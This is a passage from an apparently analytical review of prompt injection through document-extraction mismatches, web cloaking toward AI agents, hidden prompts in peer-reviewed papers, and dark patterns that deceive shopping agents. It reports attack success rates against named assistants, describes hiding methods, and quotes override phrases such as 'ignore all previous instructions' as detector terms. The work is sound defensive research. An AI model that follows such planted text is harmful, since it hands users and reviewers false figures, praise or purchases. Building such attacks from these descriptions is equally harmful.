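Two of Li's test files show the difference between unsound and incomplete extraction. A compliance report contains an invisible sentence claiming a security certification. The extractor outputs that sentence, so the extraction is unsound. A pump manual gives the maximum safe pressure in its footer, which many extractors skip, so the extraction is incomplete. The budget spreadsheet displays $1,000 but stores 1,000,000. Its extraction is both unsound and incomplete, because the model receives a false total instead of the one on the screen.

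A claim is material if it affects the answer to the user's question. A missing pressure limit matters to someone about to run a pump but not to someone asking who made it. A program that checks files before anyone has asked a question can't apply this definition exactly. Practical tools compare words or look for suspicious structures instead, so some of the mismatches they report will be real but harmless.

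### Four kinds of mismatch in PDFs

Liu and Ming generated test files from a machine-readable description of the PDF standard and looked for cases where the extracted text differed from what the page showed. They reduced these to 25 distinct mismatches in four families.

| Family | Mismatches | What happens | Hidden text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares different text from what the page shows | No |
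| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | The extractor outputs text that people can't see | Yes |
| Reading-order split | 3 | The extractor outputs visible words in another order | No |
| Font-decoding split | 8 | The file lacks information about a font, and the extractor guesses the letters wrongly | No |

A person and a text extractor can read an ordinary two-column layout in different orders. If the person reads across the rows as A B C D E F, an extractor that takes one column at a time outputs A C E B D F. The output contains every letter on the page, but anything that depended on their order has changed.

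Liu and Ming tested the 25 mismatches on 16 PDF tools, and each mismatch worked on at least one tool. Ten of the tools can both display a page and extract its text, and all ten sometimes displayed different text from what they extracted. Adobe Acrobat did this for the fewest mismatches (9), and the open-source program PDFium did it for the most (22).

### What reaches the model

Liu and Ming then tested seven commercial AI services by giving each one short documents containing the mismatches, along with ordinary requests for a summary or a fact. They counted a service as exposed to a mismatch if the model presented the planted content as part of the document at least once in ten tries. Gemini 3 was exposed to 12 of the 25 mismatches and GPT-5.4 to 21, with the others in between.

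The low threshold of one success in ten made little difference, because 161 of the 169 combinations of service, mismatch and task that met it worked at least eight times in ten. Liu and Ming also ran 1,260 controls with the same documents and prompts but without the mismatch, and no model produced the planted content. The models were therefore repeating what the extractor gave them rather than guessing.

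Those results came from the services' programming interfaces. In Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 mismatches worked on one-page files, probably because the service was reading images of the pages. When Liu and Ming added harmless pages before the planted one, still none worked at 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked at 120. The researchers suspect the service switches to text extraction for long documents to save money. It doesn't tell users, so someone who tests a short file could wrongly conclude that the service is safe for a long contract.

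Exposure to mismatches depended more on the service that handled the file than on the model. Three Claude models of different capability were exposed to the same 15 mismatches, while GPT-5.4 was exposed to 21 through OpenAI and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Asking a stronger model on the same service is a poor check because it will probably receive the same wrong text.

A model may not compare a PDF's appearance with its extracted text even when it receives both. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude receives an image of each PDF page along with the extracted text. If the service already worked this way when Liu and Ming tested it in March 2026, Claude had evidence of the conflict and still repeated planted content from 15 of the 25 mismatches.

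### Five Office files and eight assistants

Li put unique marker words in the places where an Office file can hold text, then checked which markers appeared in the output of ten extractors. The extractors' output differed from the normal Office view in 31 of these places, which Li calls channels. In 19 of them, at least one extractor output text that people can't see, and in the other 12, at least one dropped text that people can see. PowerPoint extractors mostly output hidden text, such as speaker notes, while Word extractors mostly dropped visible text.

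Li then built five files and tested each one ten times on each of four chat assistants and four coding agents. An attack counted as successful only if the response adopted the planted reading without mentioning any discrepancy.

| File | A person sees | The planted reading | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance report | No certification | A security certification | 65% |
| Pump manual | A limit of 80 psi | No limit | 58% |
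| Budget spreadsheet | $1,000 | 1,000,000 | 88% |
| Contract slide | "Contractor indemnifies Client" | "Client indemnifies Contractor" | 50% |
| Audit finding | "authorized" | "unauthorized" | 61% |

Across all 400 trials, 64% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate for each kind of file comes from a single example, so it is only a rough guide to how other files of that kind would do. The differences between products are more informative. Attacks succeeded every time against Google's Gemini assistant but 22% of the time against its coding agent, Antigravity. They succeeded 80% of the time against Anthropic's Claude assistant and 24% of the time against Claude Code. Antigravity and Claude Code unpacked the files and inspected their parts. In one trial, Antigravity reported that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000, which a reviewer would want to know.

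Li confirmed the cause by giving three recent models only the extracted text of four of the files. All three gave the planted answer every time, but answered correctly every time when Li replaced the text with an extraction from a clean version of the file. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated budget total against the individual items and found that they added up to it, because the extractor had inflated the items too. Checking a document's internal consistency won't expose a mismatch that affects every number in the same way.

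Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with 21 Office mismatches. Four services that accept Office files repeated the planted content in 48% to 76% of trials, depending on the service, and in none of 840 trials with clean versions of the files. The study also tested 13 extractors. For 5 of the 12 spreadsheet mismatches, every extractor that could open the file output the planted value instead of the one Excel displays, so comparing their outputs would not have revealed the mismatch.

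### Mismatches that nobody planted

Ordinary Office files contain many of the same structures. Li found speaker notes in 71% of a sample of presentations and footers in 56% of Word documents. An alarm triggered by speaker notes would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.4, so it would hardly change the odds of manipulation.

Liu and colleagues searched 4,263 ordinary files for their 21 structures and found at least one in 17.5% of the files. An alarm triggered by any of the 21 would therefore have a likelihood ratio below 6. But a few common features, such as picture descriptions and hidden columns, account for much of that 17.5%. Sixteen of the structures each appeared in under 2% of files of the relevant type, and six of those never appeared. Alarms for the rare structures alone could be quite informative.

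Some unintentional mismatches change a document's meaning even though the extractor keeps every word. Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, studied 6,462 policy documents and found that 32.8% used red text or highlighting, which most converters discard. They asked a model to list the requirements that each author had singled out in 76 of the documents. The model's F1 score was 0.69 with the colours preserved, but only 0.15 with text from Docling, a widely used converter.

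Besides leaving out requirements, the model wrongly listed 4.3% of the unmarked ones when it had Docling's text, compared with 1.1% when it had the colours. A compliance officer and a model could therefore disagree about which rules matter most because a converter dropped the red lettering, with no attacker involved.

### PhantomLint's consistency test

PhantomLint is a program that looks for hidden instructions in PDFs and web pages by comparing the extracted text with a picture of the page. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes the test:

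1. Extract the text in blocks and record where each block sits on the page.
2. Select the blocks that contain suspicious phrases. The default list has ten, including "ignore all previous instructions" and "give a positive review", and the program also accepts similar wording.
3. Draw the smallest region of the page that contains each selected block.
4. Read this picture with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of text into text.
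5. List the words in the extracted block that OCR didn't find in the picture.
6. Raise an alarm if these missing words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

A paper about prompt injection may visibly quote "ignore all previous instructions." OCR finds the words on the page, so the test doesn't flag the file. If the author has written the same sentence in white on a white background, OCR doesn't find it and the test flags the file, without relying on any information about how the author hid the text.

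PhantomLint caught the hidden text in all 26 files that Murray made using nine hiding methods. It also caught all 113 real documents with hidden prompts and correctly ignored 6 with visible ones. These 113 are an easy test, though. Apart from a set of already reported papers, Murray found them by searching the web for phrases common in hidden prompts, and some of those phrases are on the program's own list. A hidden prompt with unusual wording would be less likely both to turn up in the search and to trigger the program.

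Murray tested the program on 3,402 documents and measured false alarms on the 3,257 that were papers accepted by ICML, a machine learning conference. It flagged three of those papers, all wrongly, for a false alarm rate of about 0.092%. If the program caught every hidden prompt, its likelihood ratio would be about 1,100, far higher than for any alarm based on a person and a model reading the same scan.

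The phrase filter partly explains this low rate. All three false alarms happened because OCR misread text near a suspicious phrase, once because the print was very small. OCR presumably makes many other mistakes in papers full of formulas and chart labels, but these don't cause false alarms because PhantomLint only examines blocks that contain a suspicious phrase. The 0.092% is therefore the false alarm rate for detecting familiar kinds of hidden instructions. A program that reported every difference between the text and the picture would have a higher rate.

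The program uses OCR as a stand-in for a human reader, but OCR could also read nearly white text on a white background that a person would miss. The program would then have treated that text as visible and raised no alarm, so Murray blurred low-contrast regions before running OCR.

Comparing how a page looks with its extracted text can also expose forgeries aimed at people. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (2026) describes a falsified medical certificate that displayed one doctor's name while its underlying text contained another. The forger had probably covered the original name with a new one. If so, a model given the extracted text would have received the true name, while a person looking at the page would have seen the false one.

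### Looking for suspicious structures

Running OCR on page images is slow. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, so the full set of 3,257 would take about 62 hours. Liu and Ming built a faster scanner that searches the PDF's internal structure without drawing the page. It looks for features that can make people and models read different text, such as replacement text, text that the viewer doesn't draw, or missing font information. It takes under 0.3 seconds per paper, compared with over 20 seconds for drawing every page and running OCR on the same computer.

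The speed comes with many more false alarms. The scanner's font rule flagged 6.81% of 4,722 academic papers. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of these findings and all were harmless. Most came from common typesetting software that leaves out the table linking shapes to letters. The same rule flagged only 0.24% of 5,000 PDFs from the web. If it caught every attack of its kind, its likelihood ratio would be about 15 for academic papers and about 400 for web files, so a publisher and a bank using the same scanner could reasonably give its alarms very different weight.

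Suppose 100 of 100,000 academic papers contain an attack, and each method catches all the attacks it is designed for. PhantomLint would raise about 92 false alarms, so about half of its alarms would be real. The scanner's font rule would raise about 6,800 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. This comparison is a little unfair to the scanner, because its rules for replaced and hidden text flagged far fewer papers (0.02% and 0.11%) and it checks for mismatches that PhantomLint ignores.

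Liu and Ming recommend using the scanner to choose files for a slower comparison. At most about 10% of the academic papers triggered any of its rules. If only those went on to a 20-second check, the average time would be around 2.3 seconds per paper. The reviewers of their paper were also concerned that an operator can't adjust the rules to reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks.

### Reconstructing what a person sees

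Li's defence, Prism, tries to give the model the same text that a person sees in an Office file. Its first part applies the display rules in the Office file standard, for example by removing hidden text, adding footers and converting the stored 1,000,000 to the displayed 1,000. This takes about half a millisecond per file. The second part handles things that the standard leaves open, such as the order of text boxes on a slide. It draws the file with two different programs, has a vision model read both pictures, and marks the passage as ambiguous if they differ, which takes about 12 seconds.

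Li tested the first part on 28 new attack files, and it recovered the human view of all of them. Three models then answered questions about the files, and all 84 answers were wrong with an ordinary extractor's text and right with Prism's. The files varied the wording and details of attacks Prism was designed to handle, so the results are weaker evidence about entirely new attacks. The fast part also doesn't yet cover PowerPoint, and 99% of the presentations in Li's sample would need the slow part.

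An organisation can use Prism in place of its extractor, so that the model gets the corrected text and nobody has to decide whether a mismatch was deliberate. This is better than an alarm for most users, although an organisation that silently corrects its files may never learn that someone is attacking it.

Prism can also check another extractor's output and report differences. In this mode it flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), so its likelihood ratio is at most about 39. Several of the five contained a real mismatch, such as text outside the visible part of a slide. Prism flagged none of the 56 spreadsheets in the set, although Li's 7% rate of material mismatches in ordinary spreadsheets would predict about four. The test files probably contained fewer mismatches than usual, so an accounting department should expect more false alarms.

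| Method | Planted files handled correctly | False alarms | Time per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 26 of 26 | 0.09% of conference papers | 68 seconds |
| Liu and Ming's scanner | 25 of 25 | 6.81% of academic papers (font rule) | Under 0.3 seconds |
| Prism | 28 of 28 | 2.6% of Office files | 0.5 milliseconds, or 12 seconds with pictures |

The perfect scores in the second column are less impressive than they look because each tool's builders also made its test files. Liu and Ming even wrote at least one rule for each of their 25 mismatches. The last two columns are more useful for choosing between the tools.

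### Files in which nothing is hidden

Many defences look only for hidden text. A typical filter checks whether a person could see each piece of extracted text on the page, and deletes it if not. Even hidden text is hard to filter reliably. OpenDataLoader, an extractor with built-in safety filters, stopped only 3 of Liu and Ming's 11 hidden-text mismatches. The service Kimi removed many hidden paragraphs but missed a few hidden characters attached to the end of a visible code.

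A perfect filter would still miss the other 14 PDF mismatches, because they involve no hidden text. On Li's contract slide, all three text boxes are visible and only their order differs. In the budget spreadsheet, the cell is visible and the extractor outputs its stored value correctly, so the filter has nothing to delete in either file. It also can't restore the pump manual's pressure limit, because it only examines text that the extractor has output.

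PhantomLint misses similar cases. Its phrase filter would never select a false budget total, because that isn't an instruction. Even if the filter selected a reordered sentence, the program would miss the change, because it only looks for words that are missing from the picture, and a reordered sentence has none. It would also miss a footer that is absent from the extracted text, because it starts from that text. PhantomLint therefore detects some failures of soundness, as defined above, but no failures of completeness.

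Prism covers more of these cases, but its checking mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines because harmless presentations often have them. It would therefore miss the contract slide if each text box counted as a line. Going by the descriptions in Li, Murray, and Liu and Ming, none of these tools would detect the loss of red lettering that Zhao and colleagues measured, because the words are the same in both readings.

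Discarding the original file too early makes detection harder, because the extracted text includes hidden instructions but no longer shows that they were hidden. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) made 29,322 PDFs, a third of which contained hidden instructions. PromptGuard, a detector that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the attacks in the test set. A detector that also used the structure of the PDF caught 971 of 973 attacks and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, so it was about 25 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless file.

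### Attackers who expect a comparison

Reviewers who see harmless mismatches every day may dismiss one that an attacker has made to look ordinary. They can reduce this risk by checking whether a mismatch changes the answer to their question, rather than judging it by its structure. If it does, they need to find out which version of the text is right, whether or not anyone meant to mislead them.

Attackers can also use methods that the detector hasn't seen. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not test attackers who adapt to the detector, but they left some kinds of attack out of its training. On one of these, which spells out a message using parts of other text, the detector ranked the attacked PDF above its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

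Giving models only a picture of every page removes most of these mismatches, if the service can afford it. Attackers can still put instructions in the pictures. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) tested six models and found that they followed some kinds of planted instruction less often when they received page images instead of text. The protection was uneven, and trying a few variations of the attack restored much of its success against some models.

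Text that is too faint or small for a person to read but legible to a model is harder to deal with than a visible instruction, which people can at least review. Li found that text half a point high got past Prism's fast part, but has not yet tested whether the picture reader would handle it correctly. Murray could blur the pictures because PhantomLint's reader only has to detect hidden text, but a service that blurred every page to match human eyesight might also make its model worse at reading footnotes.

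## How often text meant only for AI is an attack

Tools that compare two readings of a file can show that a model received text people can't see, but not why someone put it there. The best data on how common each reason is comes from the web, where researchers can request the same page twice, once as a person's browser and once as an AI system, and compare the results. Security researchers call it cloaking when a site sends different content to different kinds of visitor, and spammers were already doing it to search engines two decades ago.

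### One page requested under sixteen identities

A program that requests a web page sends a short label naming itself, such as "Chrome" or "ChatGPT-User". Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, changed this label and kept almost everything else the same. For each page, they used the following procedure:

1. Request the page as Chrome.
2. Request it under 15 other identities in random order, with another Chrome request at a random point among them.
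3. Request it as Chrome one last time.
4. Compare each copy with the first or last Chrome copy, whichever is closer, and subtract the difference between those two.
5. Count the copy as altered if the remaining difference exceeds a threshold, set so that the extra Chrome request exceeds it on at most 1% of sites.

They also counted added sentences, because a short insertion barely changes the overall similarity of a long page. They needed the subtraction because headlines and advertisements change constantly. When they looked for any difference in the text, they flagged 7.2% of sites for the extra Chrome request and 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI identities, so nearly all of those flags would have been false alarms.

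The study began with the 10,000 most popular domains, of which 6,648 returned a page to Chrome. Many of these shared a site with other domains (one search engine had 137), and some did not respond to Chrome reliably. That left 4,705 sites to compare.

| Declared identity | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome again | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
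| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| ClaudeBot, which collects training data | 27.8% | 4.1% |

Refusals were by far the most common difference, and 1,522 sites (32%) refused at least one AI identity. Most of these refusals were probably aimed at impostors. Anthropic's real fetcher, which sends requests from a published address, received 77% of 180 sampled pages that had refused the researchers' imitation of it.

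Altered pages were much rarer, and most of the sites responsible apparently send them to any unfamiliar program. The share of sites that sent altered pages was only 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points higher for AI identities than for the unknown bot. Part of this gap is due to prerendering, in which a site that normally builds its pages by running code in the browser sends a finished copy to programs that may not run code, so that they get the same content as browsers. Between 0.2% and 0.6% of sites did this for the AI identities.

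Refusals can still make a person and an AI agent disagree. Chen and colleagues had six models answer questions from the copies each identity received. When the copy was only a refusal notice, the answers almost always differed materially from those based on the browser's copy. Someone whose agent misdescribes a popular website should check whether the site refused the agent before suspecting a trick, especially if the agent doesn't come from a large AI company and can't prove its identity.

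### From 177 suspicious sites to four

The researchers looked for text that sites had written for AI systems and sent only to them. A small language model sorted the differences and marked 177 sites, but most of the marked text was block notices and sign-in prompts. The researchers then read the candidates themselves and kept four sites. Even if the model had marked all four, only about 2% of its marks would have been correct.

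Three of the four were harmless. Two sent documentation written for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, sent AI systems a page carrying a bank's sponsored text, while browsers and Google's search crawler received the page without it. The page's code labelled the text as an advertisement, but a person who read only the AI's answer might never learn that. This site, one of 4,705, was the clearest case of cloaking in the study.

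A list of suspicious phrases did no better than the language model. It matched text on 77 sites, but 76 of them sent the same text to browsers, so it found only one of the four. The list had caught every example of AI-directed text in a test the researchers built, because they wrote the examples with the kinds of phrases on the list.

Much more of the text written for AI is public. Of the 6,648 domains, 1,144 (17%) publish a file called llms.txt with guidance for language models. About 70 of these files include instructions on how to describe the site, which of its products to recommend or why to prefer its pages to other sources. The instructions had a modest effect on six models, whose answers matched what a site wanted 56.9% of the time with the instruction in the file and 50.0% without it. Warning the models not to trust retrieved text left the gap almost unchanged.

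The study's rates for altered pages are lower bounds, because an attacker could avoid this kind of audit by sending the altered page only to an AI company's published addresses, which the researchers could not use. Chen and colleagues suggest that AI services also request each page as an ordinary browser and flag any text that appears only in the copy sent to the AI.

### Hidden instructions on ordinary pages

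Looking only at the most popular sites may also understate how common prompt injections are. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found them less often on the top 10,000 sites than on sites ranked below 100,000. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Many of the 27,860 matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. The researchers confirmed 12,075 matches as actual injections, on about one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

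The researchers checked whether people could see these texts. About 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as comments in the page's code or the headers a server sends with a page. For the other 4,608, the researchers opened the page in Chrome, waited 30 seconds for it to load and looked for the text. They counted a text as hidden if it was tiny, faint, covered by something else or off the screen. They found that 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The rest had disappeared, or their pages would not load.

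Khodayari and colleagues report that people couldn't see about 87% of the 15,387 texts, or 98% if missing texts are left out of the total. But the test counted some text as hidden that people could probably read, because its contrast limit comes from accessibility guidelines, and many people can read text with less contrast than those guidelines call for.

The researchers then grouped the texts by apparent aim. Some texts had more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

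| Apparent aim | Texts | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 58% | Output random numbers |
| Protect data | 4,093 | 27% | Do not train on this page |
| Identify AI visitors | 3,096 | 20% | Include a given word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 17% | Drop the current task for another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 10% | Treat this page as the best source |
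| Steal information | 13 | 0.1% | Reveal hidden instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but much of it looks like an attempt to keep data collectors away. Website operators placed 78% of all the texts on their own sites. Of the 2,042 sites, 1,864 had disruptive texts and 1,795 had data-protection texts, so at least 1,617 had both. An operator who asks AI companies not to copy a page and also tries to make their software print nonsense is probably trying to protect the page.

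About 10% of the texts promote something or steal information. These are the texts most clearly meant to benefit their authors at the expense of an AI system's user. The estimate is rough because some of the unclear texts may belong in this group, and because a defensive text can still spoil a summary that an innocent user asked for.

Few of the texts worked. When 13 models summarised pages containing 100 of them, the models followed the hidden instruction 3.9% of the time when given plain text and 1.1% when given the page's code. The code shows that the text is hidden, whereas in plain text it looks like part of the page. Comparing the models' summaries with a person's would therefore have exposed few of the injections, mostly because the rest had no effect. The survey would have missed instructions in unfamiliar wording, in languages other than English or inside images, and some of those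 might work better.

Google DeepMind's "AI Agent Traps" (2026), a classification of web attacks on AI agents, has a category, content injection, for attacks that exploit the gap between what people see and what machines read. One method is to put commands in a page's comments or metadata, according to SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents*. Website owners put requests not to train on their work in the same places, so text there isn't necessarily an attack.

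### Requests for praise in research papers

Authors and conference organisers have both hidden text in the same kind of academic file, for opposite purposes. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) found 18 papers on a public preprint site with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. Ten demanded only a positive review, three asked only for a recommendation to accept, and two did both. The other three listed strengths to praise and suggested minor, easily fixed faults to mention. Lin found the instructions by searching for common wording, and authors may have removed others before posting their papers.

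Some authors said they were setting a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. One of them, quoted in the Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), compared this to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who keeps stealing it. Lin replies that a real trap would contain an instruction that doesn't help the author, such as a request to review a different paper. A request for praise also makes a poor trap because a favourable review written by AI may look like any other favourable review.

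The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the same distinction in 2025. Although its reviewers were not allowed to use AI, ICML's *Publication Ethics* treats a hidden request for a favourable review as misconduct, just as offering a bribe is wrong even if the reviewer must refuse it. It accepts hidden text meant to detect AI use. The organisers found requests for praise in a handful of accepted papers but did not reject those papers, because the conference was about to start and the authors had probably booked their travel.

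Authors are still hiding requests for positive reviews in their papers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that one was found in a biomechanics paper, which the publisher has since retracted. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found another in a preprint by searching the PDF for the word "Ignore". The instruction, written inside a figure in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph, asked for a "balanced but ultimately good review". It didn't appear in the journal version of the preprint.

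### The organisers' own hidden text

ICML itself planted hidden text in papers in 2026. It had banned some reviewers from using language models at all, and all of them had either chosen this policy or said they would accept either policy. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They added an instruction to the PDF, invisible to people, that told a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a chatbot and submitted its answer unchanged would probably hand in a review containing both.

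Random phrases protect people who happen to write like a chatbot. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, which describes the method ICML adapted, that a detector based on writing style would accuse such people repeatedly. With random phrases, a false match depends only on which phrases are drawn. The dictionary contains about 14.4 billion possible pairs. If a person's review happened to use ten of the phrases, it would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the pair drawn for the paper under review would be about 1 in 320 million.

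Agarwal and colleagues put the chance of wrongly flagging even one review under the ban at 0.0001. Someone also checked every flagged review by hand, to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just reporting the hidden text. The results were as follows:

- 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews, contained evidence of a language model.
- 506 reviewers had written them, including 51 who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.
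- The organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, linked to 398 of these reviewers. The other 108 did not have a current submission tied to their reviewing.

Agarwal and colleagues admit that the method is easy to avoid, and that people knew about it for almost the whole review period. They say it may catch only the most careless reviewers, and a survey suggests it missed many others. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Dudík (2026) reports that 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model. If the ban covered half of the conference's 17,000 reviewers, a figure chosen only for illustration, that rate would mean about 1,900 broke it and the trap caught roughly a quarter of them. A flagged review would still be almost certain evidence of AI use, but an unflagged reviewer would have about an 18% chance of having used a model.

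### Objections at NeurIPS

Later in 2026, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes the reaction. Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, said a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher, called the instructions a poor mechanism that leaves the larger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the work at ICML, said researchers there had overwhelmingly supported it.

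The trap also led to a false accusation. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word files, which makes some hidden text visible. When Auer found an instruction in the first paper, Auer assumed its authors had planted it and recommended rejection. Auer withdrew the recommendation after finding hidden instructions in a second paper and reading about them online. Auer worries that other reviewers may have rejected papers for the same reason. The NeurIPS committee says it told reviewers who reported the text not to penalise the papers.

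Another objection is that the bans may not achieve much. In the experiment Dudík reports, ICML randomly assigned some reviewers either to the ban or to a policy allowing limited use of AI, and the assigned policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions. But so many reviewers broke the rules under both policies that we can learn little from the experiment about what a well-enforced ban would do.

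### Evidence of intent

The same hidden sentence can be an attack, a service or a test, so judging its intent takes other evidence, starting with who added it. In 2026, ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* banned authors from any attempt at prompt injection, but ICML itself planted hidden instructions in every paper it sent to reviewers. An alarm for hidden instructions would have gone off on all of those papers, giving it a likelihood ratio of 1. The same alarm would have been useful on the files that authors uploaded, because the organisers had not yet changed them.

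Comparing copies can also help show who planted an instruction. Atito found the same instruction in all four of the NeurIPS papers she had to review, and in the copy of her own paper that the organisers had prepared. Separate groups of authors are unlikely to plant identical text in one conference's papers. Identical wording is weaker evidence elsewhere. Lin's 18 papers, for example, used nearly identical wording, probably because their authors had copied it from one another.

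One way to tell a request for praise from a pair of random phrases is to ask who gains if the model obeys. By the same test, the bank's hidden advertisement looks worse than documentation for coding agents. But the person who gains may not have planted the text. The author who made the hot sauce comparison, for example, added the instruction without consulting the paper's co-authors. Under ICML's 2026 rules, a hidden instruction can get all of an author's submissions rejected, even if some of the authors didn't know about it.

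## Deceptive web pages tested on people and AI agents

People and AI systems can both see a dark pattern on a web page, whereas hidden instructions reach only the AI system. The AI system in these studies is an agent, which clicks and types through a website on a user's behalf. Since the person and the agent see the same deceptive page, comparing the text they received won't expose the deception. An alarm has to compare their actions, such as what they bought and which boxes they left ticked.

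### Three designs that work on both

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *SusBench*, added dark patterns to live pages on 55 shopping, travel and media websites, and wrote 313 tasks that lead a user past them. Three of the nine types worked especially well:

- Preselected option: a page offers a "Refresh+" plan for $99.99 a year, already selected, with "No, thanks" as the alternative.
- Trick wording: two buttons read "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification".
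- Hidden information: a line reads "See extra fee of the product", and the fee appears only after a click.

The researchers tested five AI agents and 29 people. The people believed they were in a study of online shopping, and afterwards 25 of them thought the deceptive patterns came from the websites themselves. People fell for 32.5% of the patterns and the agents for 32% to 38%. Half of the tasks where every reader was deceived used hidden information, and nearly all the rest used trick wording or a preselected option.

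The count for hidden information is strict because anyone who never clicked the line counted as fooled, including people who may not have cared about a fee in a simulated purchase.

Guo and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between people and any agent on any single pattern, but they had only about 30 to 45 results for each combination. People fell for 56% of the preselected options, and the agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro fell for 87%. Even that gap wasn't statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons, so people and this agent may differ more than the overall rates suggest.

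The software around a model also affected the results. Two agents worked from screenshots alone and fell for about a third of the pop-up ads, often because the close button was hard to see. The other three used Browser Use, a program that also reads the page's code and draws boxes around buttons, and fell for at most 7%. But a box around a fake checkout button could leave out the word "Advertisement" above it. Two of the three Browser Use agents fell for more than half of the disguised ads, compared with 16% for the screenshot-only agents. So two agents running the same model can disagree about a deceptive page because their software differs.

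### DECEPTICON

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) reports a much larger gap between people and agents. Its benchmark has 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. The 200 people recruited for the study fell for 31.0% of the dark patterns on the generated sites and 33.4% on the copies.

The paper's summary gives a rate above 70% for agents. On the generated sites, the four agents with the simplest software exceeded 70% (70.8% to 78.5%), but the other two fell for 59.6% and 68.3%. On the real sites, the six agents' rates ranged from 55.0% to 71.4%.

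Each generated task also has a clean version, so both a hit rate and a false alarm rate can be estimated. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the patterns. People and GPT-5 would disagree on 40% of the deceptive pages if people fell only for patterns that also fooled GPT-5, and on 58% if their errors were independent. Both succeeded every time on the clean versions, so there would have been no false alarms. Ordinary shopping would produce some, because it often lacks the single verifiable right answer that these tasks had, such as the cheapest bouquet that met the user's conditions.

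An agent that learns of a disagreement may still not correct its choice. Explaining dark patterns to the four simplest agents reduced the average rate at which they fell for them from 75% to 63%. Telling the agents which kind was on the page reduced the rate to 46%, but that test assumed a detector that was always right.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

The two groups of people did almost equally well (31.0% and 32.5%), so the contrast comes from the agents, not from differences between the participants.

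Part of the difference between the DECEPTICON and SusBench results seems to be due to the agents' software. In a smaller DECEPTICON test with 60 tasks, Cuvin and colleagues ran two purpose-built agents, from OpenAI and Anthropic, that used the same models as two of the SusBench agents. They fell for 42% and 47% of the patterns, not far above the 36% and 38% for the SusBench agents. Their failure rates in the smaller test were 38% and 28%, so they may have reached fewer of the traps.

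Differences between the tasks probably affect the results too. In DECEPTICON, GPT-5 fell for 89% of the patterns based on popularity or other people's behaviour, but in SusBench it fell for only 7%. In the SusBench example, the claim promotes a free trial that the user never asked about, so an agent can ignore it without judging whether it is honest. A DECEPTICON task can be as vague as buying the "best" air fryer, and a claim that a product is popular then looks like relevant evidence.

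### Larger models and newer agents

Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. As the Qwen2.5-VL model grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the share of dark patterns that worked on it rose from 44% to 74%. But the smallest version completed only 12% of its tasks. On at least 44% of them it neither finished nor fell for the dark pattern, so it may have avoided many dark patterns because it couldn't carry out the task.

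When Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning limit was raised from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens (pieces of text), the share of deceptive patterns that worked rose from 58% to 71% and task completion fell from 38% to 27%. In one task, a pop-up urged the model to buy a particular air fryer before it sold out. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model dismissed this as "classic marketing". With the highest limit, it closed the pop-up but later treated it as a clue that the product was worthwhile, and chose it. For a third model, o3, the share of patterns that worked stayed between 67% and 70% however much it reasoned.

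Newer models show the opposite trend in a different test. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) uses nine simulated marketplaces in which each request has exactly one best product. It runs every task with and without common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement and costs that appear late. In the general store with these techniques on, GPT-5 at low reasoning effort never bought the best product. GPT-5.5 bought it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6-Sol 52%. At high effort, GPT-5.6-Sol bought it 90% of the time.

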